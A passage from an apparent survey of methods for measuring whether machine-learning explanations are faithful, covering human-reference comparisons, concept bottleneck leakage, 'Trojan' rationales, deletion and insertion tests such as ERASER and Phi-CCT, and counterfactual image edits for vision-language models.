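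Multiplying the scores prevents a model from ranking first by explaining a few easy cases well. It also gives every explanation of a wrong answer a score of zero, even one that accurately describes the mistake, which *e-ViL* calls a simplification. S_E compares models on partly different examples, because each model's 300 rated explanations come from questions it answered correctly.

Raters most often complained that an explanation did not sufficiently justify the answer. They said this of 25.0% of e-UG's explanations, and found 15.9% untrue to the image and 7.4% nonsensical. Automatic scores were a poor substitute for human ratings. The best automatic score had a correlation of only 0.29 with human ratings over 3,566 explanations, and BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr had no statistically significant correlation with them on the VCR dataset.

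RVT received little information from the image except the names of the objects in it, yet its explanations were rated higher on average than those of PJ-X and another model that used more visual information. *e-ViL* attributes this to RVT's language model, which could write convincing explanations without relying much on the image. Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, describes a related weakness in e-UG. The part of e-UG that writes explanations receives the question and the predicted answer directly, so it can write a reason mainly from these, regardless of the evidence that led to the answer. *e-ViL* leaves measuring faithfulness to future work.

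### Regions marked by radiologists

In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) used radiologists' outlines of signs of disease to score a self-explaining classifier of chest X-rays. The classifier divides each X-ray into 64 patches, scores each patch separately and averages the scores to get its prediction. The same scores form a heat map, which shows how much each patch contributed but not what in the patch mattered.

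The map's highest point fell inside the radiologists' outline 48.5% of the time, averaged over ten kinds of finding. Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method that computes a heat map from a network's internal signals, reached 37.6% on an ordinary network with almost the same diagnostic performance. Radiologists reached 81.4%. But for findings that the classifiers detected correctly, Grad-CAM had the higher intersection over union, at 0.227 against 0.164.

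Low agreement with radiologists is not evidence that the patch scores are unfaithful, because the classifier computes its prediction from them. For an enlarged heart, the patch map hit the outline only 26.9% of the time, compared with 97.2% for radiologists. Wienholt and colleagues note that radiologists outline the whole heart, while a classifier may need only its edges. In another X-ray, the classifier wrongly diagnosed a collapsed lung, and the map highlighted a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition. A faithful map should highlight the tube, although a radiologist would not outline it as a sign of collapse.

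In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) found a case in which a map's agreement with radiologists rose while its faithfulness fell. Qiu multiplied a classifier's standard heat map by a second map showing where the X-ray looked unusual compared with 1,000 others. The second map came from a separate network that played no part in the classifier's prediction. The combined map matched 63.6% of the radiologists' boxes at a minimum intersection over union of 0.1, up from 52.7% for the original heat map.

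To measure faithfulness, Qiu covered small parts of each X-ray and recorded how the classifier's score changed. The standard map's correlation with these changes was 0.22, and the combined map's was 0.15. The combined map was also less faithful on the other networks Qiu tested. It was better at matching the regions radiologists marked, but this advantage disappeared under two other rules for turning a heat map into a box.

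### Context, extent and relevance

The background of an image can be evidence. Park and colleagues note that road biking and mountain biking involve similar objects, such as a bicycle and a helmet, but take place on a road and a mountain path respectively. If an annotator outlines only the cyclist, a classifier that correctly relies on the path gets no credit for pointing to it. Some evidence also isn't confined to a small region. To show that a sky is cloudless, a classifier would have to mark all of it, and the reader still might not know what the marking meant, so the sentence "there are no clouds" is a clearer explanation.

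Objects also tend to appear in predictable places, which raises the chance level. Qiu changed the position of each predicted box but kept its size. For an enlarged heart, a box in a fixed position met a loose overlap criterion every time, so a map's success on that finding is not evidence that it located anything. Standard heat maps beat the repositioned boxes on only two to four of the other seven findings.

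Experts given the same instructions can mark regions of different sizes. Qiu compared two groups of radiologists who had outlined the same findings, and one group's regions had a median area 68% of the other's. The radiologists beat the repositioned boxes on seven of eight findings when Qiu scored the smaller regions against the larger ones, but on four when Qiu swapped the roles. Scores also vary between hospitals. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), one network's Grad-CAM maps hit the outline for 54.1% of findings at a hospital in California and 32.7% at two hospitals in Vietnam.

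A different problem with written justifications is that they can be true of the image but irrelevant to the answer. *e-ViL* gives the example of "because it's cloudy" as a reason for saying that the sea is not calm. Even if the sky is cloudy, that does not show that there are waves. Other justifications are generic. "There is a person riding a surfboard on a wave" usually justifies the answer "surfing", but it would be false if the photograph showed a dog surfing.

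Moving from text to images can also make a reference wrong. In one e-SNLI-VE example, a caption says that a couple is getting married, which leaves open whether they are inside a church. Other captions for the same photograph describe an open-air wedding. In a sample of 535 examples from the dataset's source, 38.6% of the "neutral" labels were wrong, mostly because images show details that a single caption leaves out. For *e-ViL*, people relabeled the neutral test examples and wrote new explanations.

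### Boxes from vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and can write explanations or give the coordinates of a box. In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) laid an 8 × 8 grid over chest X-rays and asked three such models to name the square where a finding was most prominent. GPT-5 was right 49.7% of the time, GPT-4 39.1% and MedGemma, a medical model, 17.7%. Random choices would have been right 11.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier with Grad-CAM was right 59.9% of the time, and radiologists 80.1%.

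GPT-4 scored 89.1% on enlarged hearts by consistently choosing central squares. The prompt also told the models which finding was present, so the scores measure how well the models can locate a known finding, not whether they used that location to make a diagnosis.

*ViDoRe V3* (2026) tested how well models draw boxes around the evidence for answers on document pages. Human annotators' boxes had an average intersection over union of only 0.50 with one another. On pages where the annotators agreed closely, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3 Pro scored much better than on the full set but still well below people, so disagreement between annotators does not fully explain the models' low scores.

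A box can score poorly because it covers too much. In *Reading What Images Imply* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B was given the phrase "skillfully tossing" for an image of a chef with pizza dough. It drew a box around the whole chef, which had an intersection over union of 0.07. For the phrase "carefully taking out", which described a woman with a tray of nuts, it drew a box around her hands and the tray, which scored 0.76.

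Some newer references come from models instead of people. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the correct answer and instructed it to draw boxes around the evidence for that answer, leaving out background clutter. *RAVEC* (2026) used a similar procedure, but asked for one tight region and prohibited choosing the whole image or a broad half of it. These references are cheap to produce, but they too are made to justify a known answer, and the single tight region in *RAVEC* cannot represent evidence spread over a whole scene.

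Even an accurate bounding box may have no connection to the classifier's decision. In *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026), a system first decides whether an image supports a claim and writes a justification. A second model then extracts a phrase from the justification, and a separate object detector draws boxes around whatever matches the phrase. Because the boxes are drawn after the decision, they don't affect it.

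### Visual fidelity

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) proposes visual fidelity, a score that measures whether a written explanation is true of the image. GPT-4o turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about visible details, then answers them from the image. The score is the share of questions that GPT-4o answers with "yes".

In one example, a model must identify the time of day in a photograph. It answers "noon", and its explanation mentions a clock on a building and shadows that suggest the sun is at its peak. The correct answer is "afternoon". The clock is there, but the shadows do not support the explanation, so the explanation's visual fidelity is 0.50. The explanation also omits the time on the clock.

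A second score, contrastiveness, addresses such omissions by checking whether the explanation supports the chosen answer more than the alternatives. He and colleagues hide any mention of the answers in the explanation, then use another model to estimate how strongly the explanation supports each answer. They divide the value for the chosen answer by the total for all answers. The clock explanation supports "noon" at 0.98 but also "afternoon" at 0.72, so its contrastiveness is only 0.57.

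He and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4o on three sets of questions. On average, visual fidelity was 0.11 higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and contrastiveness was 0.12 higher. Contrastiveness separated right answers from wrong ones well on multiple-choice questions about everyday photographs, with a difference of 0.26, but there was almost no difference on questions from blind and partially sighted people. This was partly because the answer key marked some valid answers as wrong. An expert checked 20 of GPT-4o's supposedly wrong answers with high visual fidelity and found that 12 were valid.

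Human checks supported the method for visual fidelity. Experts judged that 95.2% of 210 generated questions were properly based on the explanation and image, and that 95.0% of GPT-4o's answers were correct. But visual fidelity measures whether an explanation matches the image, not whether it reflects how the model made its decision. If a classifier recognises a western grebe by the water around it but writes that the bird has a red eye, the explanation can still score well on both measures.

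The scores can still help someone who cannot see the image. In a user study, participants read a question, a model's answer and its explanation, and judged whether the answer was right. On the everyday photographs, showing the product of the two scores raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and lowered the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. At least part of the benefit came from GPT-4o checking the image again, which gave participants information about the photograph that the explanation lacked.

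## Classifiers that predict only from their explanation

In most of the classifiers described so far, the explanation is an extra output, and the label would be the same without it. In another design, the label depends on the explanation: a selector picks out part of the input as the explanation, and a predictor receives only that part and outputs the label.

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, argue that such explanations are faithful by construction:

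1. The predictor computes the label from the selected part and nothing else.
2. A word that the selector left out therefore cannot have affected the predictor, however complex the predictor is.
3. So anyone who sees the selected part sees everything the predictor had to work with.

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) makes the stronger claim that this design ensures "that the selected words were responsible for the classification". But the argument shows only which words the predictor saw. The predictor may have ignored some of those words, and in the bank's case the postcode could still determine what the selector passes on.

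### Selecting words

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a selector and a predictor together on beer reviews. The training data included the reviewers' ratings for appearance, smell and palate, but no highlights. Training on a review works as follows:

1. The selector reads the review and gives each word a probability of being selected.
2. The training program uses these probabilities to draw a few selections at random.
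3. The predictor estimates the rating from each selection alone.
4. The program calculates a cost for each selection: (error in the rating)² + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches). A switch is a point where the text changes from selected to unselected words or back.
5. The program adjusts the predictor to reduce its error, and the selector to make cheap selections more likely.

Three adjacent words in the middle of a review add 3λ₁ + 2λ₂ to the loss, while three scattered words add 3λ₁ + 6λ₂, so training pushes the selector toward choosing phrases.

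Lei and colleagues scored the selections by precision, the share of selected words that fell in sentences about the right aspect of the beer, as labelled by people in about 1,000 reviews. Precision was 96.3% for appearance, 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate, compared with 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3% for words chosen by attention weight. This is a lenient measure of agreement with people, since a comma in the right sentence counts as much as a descriptive word like "ruby". The training data also helped, because Lei and colleagues chose reviews in which the ratings for different aspects were less correlated. In the full data, beers that look good tend to get high ratings for smell too, so a model could have relied on the smell sentences to predict the appearance rating, and a faithful highlight would then have scored badly.

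Training both parts together is unstable. When Jain and colleagues repeated this training on short sentences labelled for sentiment, changing only the random starting point, one version's label F1 ranged from 0.49 to 0.83. Their method, FRESH, trains the parts separately. An ordinary classifier first learns to label full texts. A post-hoc method then scores how important each word was to that classifier, and a simple rule keeps the top-scoring words or phrase. A new classifier then learns to predict labels from the kept words alone. The guarantee covers only this new classifier, so the importance scores can still be wrong about the first one.

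The table gives label F1 averaged over the labels, using the best version of each design.

| Dataset | Share of text kept | Full text | Joint training | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Movie Reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

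FRESH lost almost no performance on long film reviews but lost more on single sentences, where 20% of the text is only three or four words.

Jain and colleagues also asked people to guess the label from the selected text. On film reviews, people were right 92% of the time with phrases from FRESH, 99% with human highlights and 84% with a random passage of the same length. On MultiRC, the figures were 69%, 87% and 65%. FRESH's phrases therefore helped people only slightly more than random ones on MultiRC, although its classifier did nearly as well with the selected text as with the full text.

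### Predicting named concepts first

The predictor can also receive a list of named concepts instead of words. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict concepts from an image and then predict the label from those concepts alone. For knee X-rays, the label was arthritis severity on a scale from 0 to 3, and the ten concepts included bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. For photographs of 200 bird species, the concepts were 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour.

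They compared three ways of training. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the annotators' concepts and receives predicted concepts only at test time. In sequential training, it learns from the outputs of an already trained concept predictor. Joint training trains both predictors at once to minimise the label error plus λ times the concept error.

| Training | Wrong species | Wrong bird attributes | Typical error in knee severity |
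|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 17.5% | – | 0.441 |

The low attribute error is weaker evidence than it seems, because Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attribute labels. A network could therefore get the attributes right by recognising the species first and then listing its usual features, in which case the attributes would result from the decision.

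A more direct check is to change the concepts and see how the label changes. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten predicted knee concepts with their true values, the error in predicted severity fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a jointly trained network that gave the concepts too little weight (λ = 0.01), inserting the true values slightly increased the error. The label still depended entirely on the concept values, but those values no longer represented the concepts they were named after.

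### Human highlights on FEVER

Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, built a model that usually predicts from a single sentence. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, the model pairs the claim with each sentence of the document and predicts a label for each pair. It outputs its most confident prediction and gives the sentence from that pair as the explanation. Training minimises Σ wᵢlᵢ, where lᵢ is the label error for sentence i and wᵢ is its share of the total confidence. Since the shares add up to 1, the model can reduce the total by being most confident about sentences that lead to the right label.

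The version trained on labels alone had an overlap F1 of 75.6% with the human highlights on ERASER's measure. Training on the highlights as well raised this to 87.3%. Label accuracy barely changed, from 90.1% to 90.7%. An ordinary classifier that read the whole document reached 90.2%.

The gap shows that training on human highlights makes a model select sentences more like the ones people mark. Both versions predict the label from the selected sentence, so the gap is not evidence of greater faithfulness. FEVER's highlights are not exhaustive, and some of the mismatches may be good sentences that nobody marked, so the lower score does not mean that a quarter of the explanations were false.

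Training on human highlights could make explanations less faithful. On MultiRC, Glockner and colleagues examined cases where the highlight-trained model selected the same sentence as the labels-only model plus an additional one. When the highlight-trained model labeled an answer true, the shared sentence alone produced the same label 96.8% of the time, while the additional sentence alone did so only 51.3% of the time. They suggest that the model may have selected some sentences to match the human highlights rather than to predict the label. But when it labeled an answer false, the additional sentence produced the same label more often than the shared one, 99.5% of the time compared with 79.4%.

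The FEVER model also always receives the claim, so the selected sentence is not its only input. On a test set that other researchers had built so that the claim's wording gives no clue to the label, label F1 was only 65.1% for the labels-only version and 67.8% for the other. Both versions probably relied partly on the claim's wording in the ordinary test, and readers cannot tell this from a highlighted sentence.

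### A comma for positive, a full stop for negative

Suppose a selector classifies a film review as positive or negative, then passes on a single punctuation mark. The predictor has learned to output "positive" for a comma and "negative" for a full stop.

| Review | Selected | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The plot is clever, but the acting is superb. | , | Positive |
| The plot is clever, but the acting is dreadful. | . | Negative |

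The predictor saw only a comma in the first review, and the comma determined its output. Replacing "superb" with "dreadful" still reversed the label, although neither word appears in the explanation. The joint training used by Lei and colleagues does not discourage this code. It penalizes a comma no more than any other single word and less than a phrase, and the labels are as accurate as the selector's classification of the reviews.

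In their second paper, Jacovi and Goldberg call such cases Trojan explanations. They also describe a subtler version, in which the selector processes a long, mixed product review and passes on only the word "nice". The word looks like a sensible reason for a positive label, but the selector has already chosen the label using words the reader never sees. Their example of the review mentioning Iran works the same way.

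To test whether real selections carry such information, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to predict a model's label from only the positions of the selected words. On IMDB film reviews, where guessing scores 50%, the network reached 69.1% for the joint design and 54.2% for FRESH. On news stories with four topics, where guessing scores 25%, it reached 41.4% for the joint design and 35.4% for FRESH.

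Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove that the predictors used the positions. If reviewers usually put praise and complaints in different places, a selector that wasn't using position to encode the label would produce a similar pattern. FRESH's selector gets no feedback from the final predictor, so training can't produce a code between them. But its selections come from a classifier trained on the labels, and the final predictor can learn any pattern in those selections.

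### Leakage through concept scores

Concept bottlenecks have a similar problem if they pass on probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Suppose the bank's only concept is "salary too low", and the concept predictor outputs 0.91 for low earners from listed postcodes and 0.92 for other low earners. Both scores mean "yes", but the label predictor can learn to reject at 0.91 and approve at 0.92, so that the postcode determines the decision through the salary score.

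*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the label, c is the yes-or-no concept, ĉ is its probability score and H is the remaining uncertainty. If the correct decision is "reject" for exactly half of the low earners, knowing only that the salary is low leaves one bit of uncertainty. If the score then reveals the decision exactly, the leakage is one bit.

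In an extreme case, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) used the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5" to predict whether handwritten digits other than 4 and 5 were odd or even. Both concepts were false for every digit, so their true values gave no information about the label, but the probability scores did.

Concepts with low leakage can still be an unfaithful explanation. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as the extra information about the label that predicted concepts carried compared with true concepts. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.0523, and a design called ECBM scored 0.0017. But ECBM predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so the concepts may play no part in the prediction.

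### How well the remedies work

Rounding the bank's scores of 0.91 and 0.92 to "yes" removes the code. Independent training also stops the label predictor from learning a code, because the predictor is not trained on the scores. In the bird experiment, the error rate was 4.1 percentage points higher with independent training than with joint training, although leakage may not explain all of the difference.

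Rounding is less reliable when there are many concepts, because even eight yes-or-no answers have 256 combinations, enough to give each of the 200 bird species its own code. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more information about handwritten digits than expected.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The shuffled concepts carry no information about the image or its class, so accuracy above chance must come from something else. The paper's model showed no sign of leakage in this test or in one that replaced its predicted concepts with true ones. The label-free concept bottleneck, an earlier design, leaked strongly through its continuous scores. Some researchers accept leakage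 as a trade-off, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that forcing a model to predict from the concepts alone can substantially reduce its accuracy.

When the explanation is a selection of words or image regions, *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proposes training the predictor on randomly chosen parts of the input. This predictor sees commas from positive and negative reviews alike, so commas barely help it predict the label and the code stops working. The paper uses the predictor both to score other methods' selections and to train a new selector, REAL-X. On images, REAL-X's selections led to better predictions than those of earlier methods, which tended to encode the label. However, this approach would not detect the selector that passes on "nice", because "nice" is evidence of a positive review wherever it comes from.

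Jacovi and Goldberg suggest reversing the order. The predictor labels the full text, the selector picks some words, and the predictor must then give the same label to those words alone. The selector can no longer influence the decision, and accuracy does not fall. But the selected words are only evidence that supports the label, and may leave out what mattered most in the full text. The check can also be too easy to pass. If the bank's classifier rejects every incomplete application, it will also reject any extract from a rejected application, so any such extract will pass.

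### Why written explanations are harder

When a system writes an explanation first and predicts from it alone, errors in the explanation carry over to the label. Wiegreffe and colleagues used T5, a language model from Google, to compare this kind of pipeline with a single model that outputs the label and explanation together. On commonsense questions with three choices, the single model answered 64.8% correctly and the pipeline 53.5%, although the pipeline had twice as many parameters. The gap was smaller on e-SNLI, where the single model scored 90.8% and the pipeline 89.1%.

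Part of the problem was that the explanation generator had never seen labels. But even human explanations often did not contain enough information. One question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time". This makes sense alongside the question, but the pipeline's predictor sees only the explanation and the choices. When Wiegreffe and colleagues also gave a model the question, accuracy with human explanations rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. On a version with five choices, it rose from 68.6% to 80.8%. For e-SNLI, whose annotators were told to write self-contained explanations, accuracy rose by only one point.

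These results show that a pipeline can be a worse classifier, not that its explanations are less faithful. A joint model is more accurate, but its design doesn't guarantee that its label and explanation are connected, so Wiegreffe and colleagues devised two checks for that connection.

### Two checks on joint models

Robustness equivalence tests whether the label and the explanation break down under the same amount of noise. Wiegreffe and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of the input words and gradually increased its variance. They counted how many labels changed, and measured explanation quality by how much adding the explanation to the input improved another model's accuracy. On the three-choice questions, both outputs were fairly stable up to a variance of 15 and broke down at 20. The results on the five-choice questions and e-SNLI were similar.

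This is weak evidence of a connection. A single network generates the label and explanation as one string of text, and strong noise turned the whole string into nonsense. The quality measure also depends on the label. As Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge, an explanation can score badly because it is poor or because it explains a wrong label.

Feature importance agreement tests whether the same input words matter to a model's label and its explanation. The researchers measured how sensitive the label was to each word, hid the top 10%, 20% or 30% of words, and retrained the model. If this made the explanations worse than hiding random words did, the words that mattered for the label also mattered for the explanation. They also hid the words that mattered most for the explanation and measured label accuracy. The model passed in both directions on all three datasets.

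Wiegreffe and colleagues describe these properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. If the words that determine the label had no effect on the explanation, it could hardly describe how the model used them. But suppose the bank's classifier rejects an applicant because of their postcode, then writes "salary too low" because that is the usual explanation for a rejection. Hiding the postcode would affect both the label and the explanation, and enough noise would disrupt both. The classifier could therefore pass both checks without mentioning the postcode.

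## Tests that change the input or the model's internal state

An explanation can be unfaithful because it names something that had no effect on the prediction, or because it leaves out something that did. Researchers test for both faults by changing part of the input, or part of the model's internal state, and recording how the prediction changes. These tests don't use human reference explanations, so an explanation that accurately reports a bad reason can score well.

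### Deleting the highlighted words

Alongside its scores for agreement with people, the ERASER benchmark of DeYoung and colleagues includes two tests of this kind. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label, and let r be the highlighted words. Then:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

High comprehensiveness means the model became much less confident without the highlighted words. For sufficiency, lower is better, because a low score means the model was about as confident with the highlighted words alone as with the full text.

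Suppose the bank's classifier relies mainly on postcodes and gives "reject" a probability of 0.90 for one applicant. This table compares two possible highlights.

| Highlight | Probability without it | Probability with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Salary | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

A loan officer would highlight the applicant's salary, but deleting it barely changes the classifier's prediction. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores can also differ. Suppose an application contains two reasons for rejection, and the classifier would reject it for either one. A highlight of one reason has good sufficiency because that reason alone leads to rejection, but low comprehensiveness because the other reason remains when the highlighted text is deleted.

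Longer highlights have an advantage, since deleting half of an application will usually change the prediction. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues therefore averaged the results of deleting the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They also ranked words at random for comparison.

| Dataset | Method | Agreement with people (AUPRC) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
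|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Attention | 0.525 | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| BoolQ | LIME | 0.073 | 0.028 | −0.154 |
| BoolQ | Random | 0.074 | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| MultiRC | Attention | 0.244 | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| MultiRC | LIME | 0.208 | 0.213 | −0.079 |
| MultiRC | Random | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.081 |

On BoolQ, attention weights matched the human highlights far better than LIME did, but LIME did better on both deletion tests. The difference in comprehensiveness is tiny, and the model did poorly on the task, with a label F1 of only 0.471. MultiRC gives stronger evidence. Deleting the words LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.213 on average, while deleting the words with the most attention had hardly more effect than deleting random words.

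LIME beat attention on both tests in all seven datasets, partly because LIME, like the tests, relies on altering the text.

### When the altered text looks strange

A common objection is that a text with missing words is unlike anything in the model's training data. If every application in the bank's training set included a salary, the classifier may become less confident without one just because the application is unusual. The drop in confidence would then be weak evidence of how much the salary mattered in the original decision.

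Comparing the result with random deletions helps, because those also damage the text. But removing a noun may make a sentence stranger than removing "the", so the comparison does not fully separate a word's importance from the oddness of the text without it. DeYoung and colleagues mention, but did not try, retraining the model on texts with the words deleted. The retrained model is used to gaps, but it is a different model and may learn to use the postcode when the salary is missing, even if the original never did.

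Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, replaced the deleted words with the marker "REDACTED". In the prompt, they told the model to expect such markers and allowed it to answer "unknown". These instructions barely changed the accuracy of Llama 2 70B on intact texts. Results were also similar when the model inserted the markers itself, which they take as a sign that the markers cause no problems. This last inference is weak, because a model can write unusual text on request without having learned to classify it.

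Replacing words with others that change the right answer avoids gaps. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* compared this with adding random noise to a model's numerical representation of the words. A small Gemma 2 model had to judge whether a statement was illogical. With noise, it gave the two possible answers similar probabilities, as if it could no longer do the task. When the researchers swapped in words that made the statement logical, it switched to the other answer. But the result of replacement depends on the substitute. If the bank's classifier penalises both the old postcode and the new one, the test will wrongly suggest that postcodes don't matter.

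### Checking a model against its own edits

Madsen and colleagues used these changes to test explanations that language models write on request. They asked each model to label a text, then to give one of three kinds of explanation, and then to label the altered text. They made each request in a new conversation so that the model could not use the earlier exchange to produce the expected answer.

A counterfactual explanation is an edited text that should reverse the label, and it passes if the model gives it the requested label. A feature attribution is a list of the words the model needs to decide, and a redaction is a copy of the text in which the model has blanked out those words. Both pass if the model answers "unknown" when given the text without those words.

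Madsen and colleagues ran their tests on film reviews, two sets of questions about stories (bAbI and MCTest) and RTE, where the task is to decide whether a paragraph implies a statement. They counted only texts that the model had initially labelled correctly.

| Explanation | Better results | Poor results |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Llama 2 and Mistral on film reviews | Falcon on every task |
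| Feature attribution | Llama 2 70B on RTE and bAbI, Mistral 7B on film reviews | Llama 2 7B and Falcon 7B |
| Redaction | Llama 2 70B on RTE and bAbI, Falcon 40B on film reviews and MCTest | Falcon 40B on bAbI, where the smaller Falcon did better |

For film reviews, the best kind of explanation differed between model families. Rewording the prompts made little difference for Llama 2 70B, so the pattern is not due to one particular phrasing. Madsen and colleagues conclude that people should not trust self-explanations in general. These models all date from 2023, and the film-review edits in the study by Kalyvas and colleagues suggest that newer ones may do better.

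A model can also pass this test without giving an informative explanation. In one example, Llama 2 70B labelled a review of a film about the outlaw Ned Kelly "negative". When asked to make the review positive with as few edits as possible, the model rewrote almost all of it and invented praise for the film. The model then labelled the new text positive, so the explanation counted as faithful, but it doesn't show which words led to the original negative label.

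A list of important words can also pass the test when it includes words that may not have affected the answer. In deciding whether a paragraph implied that Microsoft's Hotmail had raised its storage to 250MB, the model listed "Hotmail" and "250MB", but also "Google", "Yahoo" and "Lycos", which the paragraph mentions only as rivals. The model answered "unknown" when all the listed words were blanked out, so the whole list passed. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass by redacting an entire text, though they did not see this happen.

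### Adding a word and looking for it in the explanation

Deletion tests remove what the explanation mentions, so they are poor at finding what it leaves out. To look for omissions, researchers use insertion tests, in which they add a word or phrase to the input, see whether the prediction changes, and check whether the new explanation mentions the addition.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. A model answers "to be helpful", but might switch to "to take credit" if the question says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. The added word caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy, not just Jordan's ambition.

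Pepa Atanasova and colleagues introduced a test of this kind for written explanations in 2023. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) describes several of its limitations. The added word may change how the model interprets the rest of the text, so that the new answer depends on other words. A search for the exact word also misses paraphrases such as "without telling anyone". A model that copies the whole question into its explanation will always mention the added word and so pass the test.

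*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* identifies another problem with scoring. Its rule passes any explanation when the added word does not change the prediction, although this shows only that the prediction is stable. Among instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, such cases made up 10% to 70% of a dataset. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 81% on a commonsense task, up from 24% before instruction tuning, but some of that gap may reflect steadier answers rather than better explanations.

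Phi-CCT, a measure that Siegel and colleagues introduced in 2025, corrects for explanations that mention inserted words indiscriminately by also counting the insertions that leave the prediction unchanged. It is the correlation, across insertions, between whether the inserted word changed the prediction (influence) and whether the explanation mentions that word. Suppose researchers make 100 insertions and get these results:

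| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Word changed the prediction | 12 | 8 |
| Word didn't change the prediction | 16 | 64 |

The correlation is the product of the two matching cells minus the product of the two mismatching cells, divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

(12 × 64 − 8 × 16) / √(20 × 80 × 28 × 72) = 640 / 1,796 ≈ 0.36

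Phi-CCT has a maximum of 1, which a model reaches if it mentions every added word that changes the prediction and no others. Suppose a second model mentions 90% of the added words whether or not they change the prediction, so that the rows are 18 and 2, and 72 and 8. If the researchers counted only the influential words, this model would look better than the first, because it mentions 90% of them and the first mentions 60%. But its Phi-CCT is zero, because 18 × 8 equals 2 × 72. Cheah and colleagues also assign zero to a model that always mentions the added word or never does. An earlier version of the measure, CCT, uses the size of the change in the model's probabilities instead of whether the prediction changed.

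In experiments by Cheah and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B scored near zero before any training to improve the score. Whether these models mentioned an added word was therefore almost no guide to whether the word had changed their answer.

Even a high Phi-CCT is only limited evidence of faithfulness. An explanation can mention a word without giving it as a reason, for example by repeating "secretly" while summarising the question. The measure also covers only the words that researchers add, so a model could report these accurately and still be wrong about which parts of the original text determined its first answer.

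### Editing the object that an explanation cites

Modern image editors make it possible to test explanations of photographs in a similar way. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, automated the procedure as follows:

1. A vision-language model answers a question about a photograph and explains its answer.
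2. A language model picks out a visual feature that the explanation cites and writes an instruction for changing it.
3. An image editor changes that feature and leaves the rest of the image alone.
4. The vision-language model answers the same question about the edited image and explains its new answer.
5. A language model judges whether the new answer fits the edit and whether the new explanation acknowledges it. The score is 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise.

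Ding and colleagues tested five models on 120 hand-picked pairs of images and questions.

| Model | Answer fits the edit | Explanation acknowledges it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.599 | 0.503 | 0.435 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.605 | 0.622 | 0.504 |
| InternVL3 14B | 0.604 | 0.652 | 0.556 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 0.658 | 0.626 | 0.559 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.712 | 0.743 | 0.674 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's lead depends on which model is the judge. In these results, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge and also chose the edits. When Qwen3-235B did both jobs, Flash's score fell from 0.674 to 0.555, a drop as large as its lead over the next-best model. Changing the image editor moved the score by at most 0.03.

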